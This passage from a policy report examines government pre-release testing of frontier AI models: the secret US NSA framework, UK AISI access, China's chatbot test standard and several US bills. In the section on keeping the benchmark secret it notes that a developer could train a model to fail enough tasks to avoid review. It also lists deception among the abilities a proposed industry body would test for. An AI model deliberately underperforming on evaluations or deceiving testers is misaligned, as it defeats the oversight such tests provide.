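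The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. A White House official said they had finished on time and were discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

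Officials went through the framework with staff from leading technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

There is a case for that exemption, since open models have been less capable than the best closed ones and the government can test them without the developer's help once they are released. But a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so early testing is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Open models also catch up quickly. AISI found in July that two leading open models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model that can break into Zero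 Energy could appear in the first half of 2027.

The secrecy also gives large companies an advantage, because a large developer that has read the rules can plan its launch around them, while a start-up has to guess whether its next model will be covered. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

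The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records under freedom of information law and sued federal agencies over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages. Protect Democracy gave them to the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who described the framework as only "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

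The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October, a month after the CBS News report, and it appears not to have been officially released by early December. The administration and AI companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, but these apply to their separate voluntary accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

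### Should the NSA mark its own exam?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

Suppose the secret benchmark has 50 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 30. Ten of the tasks have a fault that makes them impossible. A model that would have solved 35, including seven of the faulty ones, scores 28 and is not reviewed. The developer has no reason to complain, and the public never hears of the fault. AISI made a setup error in Zero Energy too, but disclosed it, so readers could take it into account.

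The order's wording is less clear than the objection implies. It says the NSA director makes "such a determination" just after telling the agencies to determine the threshold, and it does not separately name who applies that threshold to each model. The published framework might settle the question. Until then, Liu's reading is reasonable, and the ambiguity is a problem for developers who want to know whose decision they might have to challenge.

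Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They already have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified material. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, so that an applicant such as a bank could find out why it had been turned down.

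This would probably catch technical errors, though it would take some time. It would do less for independence from the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already employs many of them. A research centre that relies on the department for contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. The proposal would work better if the assessors also had to send their findings to Congress.

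There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well on them, or to fail enough of them to avoid a review. Some tasks may rely on software flaws that nobody has fixed, or on methods that American spies use. A foreign government could infer from the threshold alone which attacks American officials think their networks can't withstand. Sharing the material with more assessors would make a leak more likely. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems already creates a target for attackers.

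These reasons are much weaker for the framework. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified, but not the framework, which should cover rules including how a developer applies, how long officials keep the model and how they choose partners. Publishing those rules would not help anyone write malicious software. AISI has shown that a government can also publish scores, costs and test conditions while withholding the details of an attack. A similar summary from the NSA would let outsiders judge the quality of the American tests.

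### Washington first, then London

The new American policy soon affected Britain's access. Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (City AM, 25 September) that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The White House wanted American systems to be secure before companies shared the models with allies.

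Anthropic appeared to have complied already, since it had not given AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. It said access was initially limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). De Zoete had acknowledged earlier in September that AISI did not have the model, but said the institute kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

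The American position has some logic, because a model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous to everyone, and each additional organisation that holds an early copy is another place from which someone could steal it. But Britain's testers had helped examine American models since 2024, and they may find flaws that American officials miss. British banks and hospitals face the same attackers. If Washington uses its full 30 days and AISI then needs four more days, both governments could still finish before the public launch, provided the developer allows enough time.

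On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, so companies could again share models with AISI before release (Rozen, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was by then preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

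AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra the following month suggests that the reversal was real, at least for OpenAI. It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed giving AISI its newest models before release. The episode showed that AISI's access depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the companies, and a British law could not easily change this. Parliament could require developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but they might respond by selling it there later or not at all.

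Other countries have even less access of their own, and governments have partly made up for this by working together. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. An international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to agree on better methods. AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May to share research findings, and Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Shared methods help a small institute test any model it can download, but they don't give it early access to the most capable closed models.

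## Making release depend on a test: China's rules and bills in the US Congress

British and American government testers depend on developers' goodwill partly because developers can launch a model that the testers haven't tested. A stricter rule forbids the launch until the model passes a test or an official approves the launch. China has had such a rule since 2023 for chatbots and similar services offered to the public. Members of the US Congress proposed several versions in 2025 and 2026, but none had become law by early December 2026.

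Politicians use "mandatory testing" for four different powers. Under an access rule, a developer hands over its model some weeks before launch and may then release it whatever the testers find. Under a pass mark, it may launch the model only if the model scores well enough. Under a licence, an official decides, and may consider more than the score. Under a stop order, the developer can launch without asking, but an official can order it to stop.

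### How a Chinese chatbot gets to market

In July 2023 seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services. The measures require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description officials can apply to almost any popular chatbot. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt from both requirements.

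In early 2024, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards published TC260-003, a technical document that set out what the assessment should contain, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The national standard developed from it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. The T marks it as recommended, so its force comes from officials using it to review filings.

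The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "core socialist values", from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to spreading pornography or harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health
- five commercial violations, such as copying protected work or revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation
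- two kinds of unreliable answer in sensitive uses such as medicine and finance

Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and fraud do not appear by name in China's test, though a request for a bomb recipe could fall under terrorism or the catch-all for illegal content. The test therefore deals mostly with speech, while the American proposals focus mostly on dangerous abilities.

The company that offers the service does most of the testing. The 2024 document, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, applies to providers "carrying out safety assessments" and also serves as a reference for officials. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China tested models with their own batches of questions during the review, so a company whose own test was too easy could still fail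 the review.

Checks begin before the model exists. The company samples each source of training data and must leave out any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". That limit was already in the draft of October 2023, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* noted. The company then tests the model's replies with three banks of questions, which it writes itself and updates every month:

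| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 marked by software | At least 90% of replies free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The largest bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. The questions the model should answer cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused to discuss anything sensitive would fail the third test, even though it would pass the second.

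### One sample, marked

Suppose a bank in Shanghai wants to launch a chatbot that falls under these rules. Its staff check 1,000 replies and find prohibited content in 70. Software checks another 1,000 and finds it in 90. Both samples pass, with 93 and 91 per cent of replies acceptable. The chatbot refuses 287 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 95.7 per cent, which is enough to pass. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6 per cent, and the limit is 5 per cent. A service has to pass every part, so the bank must make the chatbot less cautious without letting it answer more than two of the forbidden questions it now refuses.

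A chatbot that falls just short of the standard can still pass by chance. One that gives clean replies to 89 per cent of a very large question bank should fail, but it has about a 17 per cent chance of passing on a random sample of 1,000. If a company with such a chatbot drew five samples and submitted the best result, it would pass about 60 per cent of the time. Officials could prevent this by drawing the sample themselves.

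The pass marks also apply to all the risks combined, and the standard sets no minimum for each one. If 50 of 2,000 questions are on ethnic hatred, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A chatbot that failed all 25 and nothing else would score 97.5 per cent. In the refusal test, it could fail every question on the same subject, about 12 of 300, and still pass with 96 per cent. A combined score may be tolerable for insults, but an American or European law that tested for weapons advice would need a separate and much stricter pass mark for it.

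This is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming, since the company writes the questions beforehand and nobody has to follow up on a weakness. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. If a company trained and tested on the same questions, a high score would show mainly that the model had learned the answers. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because providers must announce that they will suspend or otherwise restrict users who repeatedly enter prohibited requests, as the student who sent 3,000 scam prompts did.

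CSET's translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts, because its developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The system still gives officials a routine chance to look at a service before the public can use it, which no American agency has under a testing law.

### Warner's 45 days

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed two compulsory schemes in 2026. His Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July as S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before launch. Developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. At the minimum rate, three months of noncompliance would cost about $9 million, a small sum for the largest developers.

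The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their models, but King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill doesn't say what happens if the 21 days run out or the two sides disagree about a result. The text published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition avoids the faults of a compute threshold, but a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until somebody has tested it.

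By September Warner had a shorter bill, which he called "as pared down as possible". It would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. The 45 days include about 31 working days, roughly 50% more than the EU's code treats as enough for most tests.

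On 29 September, the day technology executives signed their accord at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. If he meant that courts should decide, the government would have to present its evidence to a judge before holding a model back. That would make the power harder to abuse, but a judge would need expert help to understand the tests.

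Warner said he would keep pushing for the bill (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz had been working on a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. In early September, people involved described it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Stan reported that a draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. But on the morning of Warner's attempt, Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

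### Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation programme

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the oldest of these bills and poses the greatest financial threat to developers. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a model or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department runs the national laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons, so it already has secure buildings, supercomputers and scientists who can handle secrets.

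The bill would prohibit a developer from launching if it stayed out of the programme or withheld material that officials asked for, but it would not require a passing result. A developer that cooperated fully could still launch after an alarming result, unless another law stopped it. The officials would learn about the danger, though, and could ask Congress for more power.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, on 29 September 2025 and was still there a year later. In mid-September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley also argued in The Washington Post, on national security grounds, for compulsory testing before deployment, which shows that the idea has some support in Trump's party.

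### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three more proposals were under consideration by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer). They differ most in who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission in advance.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as H.R. 9925, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It imposed greater duties on larger developers. An under secretary of commerce would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check the largest developers, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026).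 Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking. The new version contains no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier would have little to measure a model against except the developer's own framework.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would require a full licence, meaning a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the testing. Schiff, a California Democrat, had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He liked the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies, and thought only a law could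 make every company accept them.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Maloy, from Utah, is its only Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against official standards before the companies deployed them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of their development, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

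| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers the duty | Can the government block release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, July 2026 | NSA | Planned launch of a model with dangerous abilities | No, but the NSA gets 21 days' access | Introduced |
| Warner, September 2026 | AI Safety Board has access | Planned release of a frontier model | Access alone gives no veto; the board could enforce technical standards | Blocked by Cruz's objection |
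| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | Deployment of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes, if the developer does not take part | In committee |
| FRONTIER, revised | Licensed private verifiers | Size of the developer and its models | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Revised text from Trahan |
| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | Planned release of an advanced model | Yes, release needs approval | Introduced |
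| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Internal or external deployment | Yes, if the model fails standards or seems too dangerous | Discussion draft |

The bills have poor prospects in this Congress. In the House, 11 AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the session ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

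### A regulator that the industry pays for

A private body could also make release depend on a test. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

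*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats this as a reasonable idea with most of the hard decisions still to be made. Its three authors include Vinh Nguyen, who later wrote about the White House task force, and Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser. Their first worry is money, for the same reason that critics worry about developers paying their own testers. At FINRA, public members of the board must outnumber industry members. But a public member may later join a bank's board or hope to work for a bank, and over the years the majority can come to think like the industry even if the rules stay the same.

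Unlike a stockbrokers' regulator, a body with early access to every leading model would also hold secrets that a foreign army would want. It would be one of the best targets in the world for spies, and its findings might be classified. The public would learn little if intelligence agencies took charge to protect those findings, but a body that kept its distance from the agencies might fail to recognise a dangerous ability when it found one.

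Under the proposal by Nguyen and his co-authors, only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. This makes sense, because a company gains much more from moving the pass mark than from funding the computers that calculate the score. The proposal would still leave open who could stop a launch, and a private body could hardly do that without legal authority.

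### What the government will buy

Purchasing rules are a narrower way to make developers test. The government buys only models that meet a condition, but developers that reject the condition can still sell to other customers. The Trump administration's rule on ideological bias works this way. Congress can also write such rules. In July, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced a package that included a ban on federal purchases of AI able to generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images.

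Warner's condition would be hard to check. An agency would need someone to test whether a model can make illegal images, and in the United States that tester might be committing a crime. The ban would work better alongside a legal defence for authorised testers, like the one Britain has begun to create.

How much a purchasing rule achieves depends on how much the government spends. If the extra testing costs $20 million, a developer that makes $300 million a year in profit from federal contracts will test, while one that makes $5 million will give up the contracts. When a company sells the same model to everyone, private customers such as the bank also benefit from the test, but the company is free to make a special version for the government and sell the bank the untested one. A purchasing rule is clearly too weak for a danger that can spread from any customer to everyone else, such as help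 with a pathogen.

### Delay and the race with China

The most obvious drawback of a compulsory test is delay. Developers can use some of the waiting time to prepare the launch, so a 45-day review may delay it by less than 45 days. Delays to updates are a bigger problem. A developer that improves its model every two weeks would have about three versions waiting at any moment if each needed a 45-day review. If one of them fixed a fault that made the model tell bank customers to reveal their PINs, the bank would have to keep the faulty version for more than six weeks. A workable law has to exempt repairs, but a repair can also add a dangerous ability. The July version of FRONTIER left a new office to define a "substantial modification", and companies would fight hard over that definition.

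China already makes developers test public services before release, and its companies have still produced the strongest open-weight models, which complicates Cruz's argument about China. But the Chinese test is mostly about content, and a company can pass it with questions it wrote itself. A serious test of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking could take much longer.

On AISI's figures, open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at cyber tasks. As a rough estimate of the effect on the American lead, a 45-day delay would use up between about a fifth and three-eighths of that gap. However, the delay would apply to the public launch, and American researchers and security agencies could already be using the model. The argument is strongest against a rule like SAFE AI's that also delays internal use, because developers use their newest models to build the next ones.

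A rule on releases in America also would not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. Congress could forbid American companies to offer untested Chinese models as a service, but a criminal could still run a copy at home. This weakens the case for holding back an American model whose abilities are already available elsewhere, but has much less effect on the case for testing a model that is months ahead of anything criminals can download.

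### Speech, favouritism and scarce testers

American courts distrust licences to publish more than any other form of regulation. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to publish encryption software online. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the case was over. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. People can run model weights but can hardly read them, and no court has settled how far this reasoning applies to them.

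Whether an American court upheld a release test would probably depend heavily on the harms it covered. The government can argue that a test for attacks on power stations concerns what a model does. A test that blocked a chatbot because of its opinions, as China's does, would almost certainly be struck down. SAFE AI and MONITOR would therefore be easier to defend if Congress limited the power to block models to narrow, measurable dangers. This is another argument for a short list of harms, which would leave discrimination to other laws.

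Large firms can afford a test more easily than small ones. A $5 million review would take 5 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns $100 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent if it earns $50 billion. Tiered duties like FRONTIER's reduce this problem, but they do not stop the largest firms from helping to write the test. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted China's standard, and American firms would surely want the same role. Excluding such firms would be foolish because they know the subject best, but they also benefit from tests that suit their own models. The July version of FRONTIER would have required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

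Politicians can capture a licensing system too. An official who can delay one company's launch by a month can do its rival a large favour, and the administration already has some of this power without a statute. Like Conner, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls the current arrangement a de facto licensing system. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), a group of senators asked the White House in August to explain the standards and process it uses to restrict a model. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal could protect companies from favouritism better than they are protected now. American developers no longer release their most capable models in an unregulated market, although opponents often compare licensing with one.

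Companies also object to showing outsiders so much. When a House draft in June proposed compulsory audits, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The precautions that embedded evaluators already use would address much of this concern.

Finding people to do the tests may be the hardest practical problem. Apollo is sending six evaluators to OpenAI. If the government put that many in each of ten companies, it would need 60 specialists, many more than the EU's AI Office has for AI safety, and it would still have to hire people to set standards and handle appeals. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the jobs the July bill would have given one new office, including licensing the verifiers, reviewing incident reports, updating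 the thresholds, collecting fees and advising on emergency orders. Private verifiers would spread the work but would recruit from the same small group of experts. An understaffed regulator would either approve models it had barely examined or delay safe ones.

### When a mistake cannot be reversed

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that some harms, such as the spread of a pathogen or of dangerous model weights, cannot be undone. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Requiring approval is therefore more useful against these dangers than against fraud or insults.

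Supporters also doubt that developers will hold back a profitable model voluntarily. Senator Brian Schatz, who cosponsored Warner's September bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety before their share price. OpenAI halted a launch that same week, which shows that companies sometimes do hold back. But a rival gains customers whenever a careful company waits, and a common rule removes that advantage if it covers both companies.

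Whether approval is worth its costs depends on how common dangerous models are and how good the test is. Suppose ten of 200 new models over ten years are dangerous. A test that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly holds back 10 per cent of the safe ones would stop eight dangerous models and delay 19 safe ones. If each wrongful delay cost $80 million, the total would be $1.52 billion, excluding the cost of the tests. The rule would pay for itself if the eight models would have done more than $190 million of damage each, well below the $1 billion at which California calls an incident catastrophic. If only one of the 200 models were dangerous, the break-even damage would rise to about $2 billion per dangerous model stopped. People who agree about the quality of the tests can therefore still disagree about the law if they disagree about how likely catastrophes are.

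A test before public release would still have come too late for the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, which happened during developers' own tests. Of the three December proposals, SAFE AI deals with this most directly, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.
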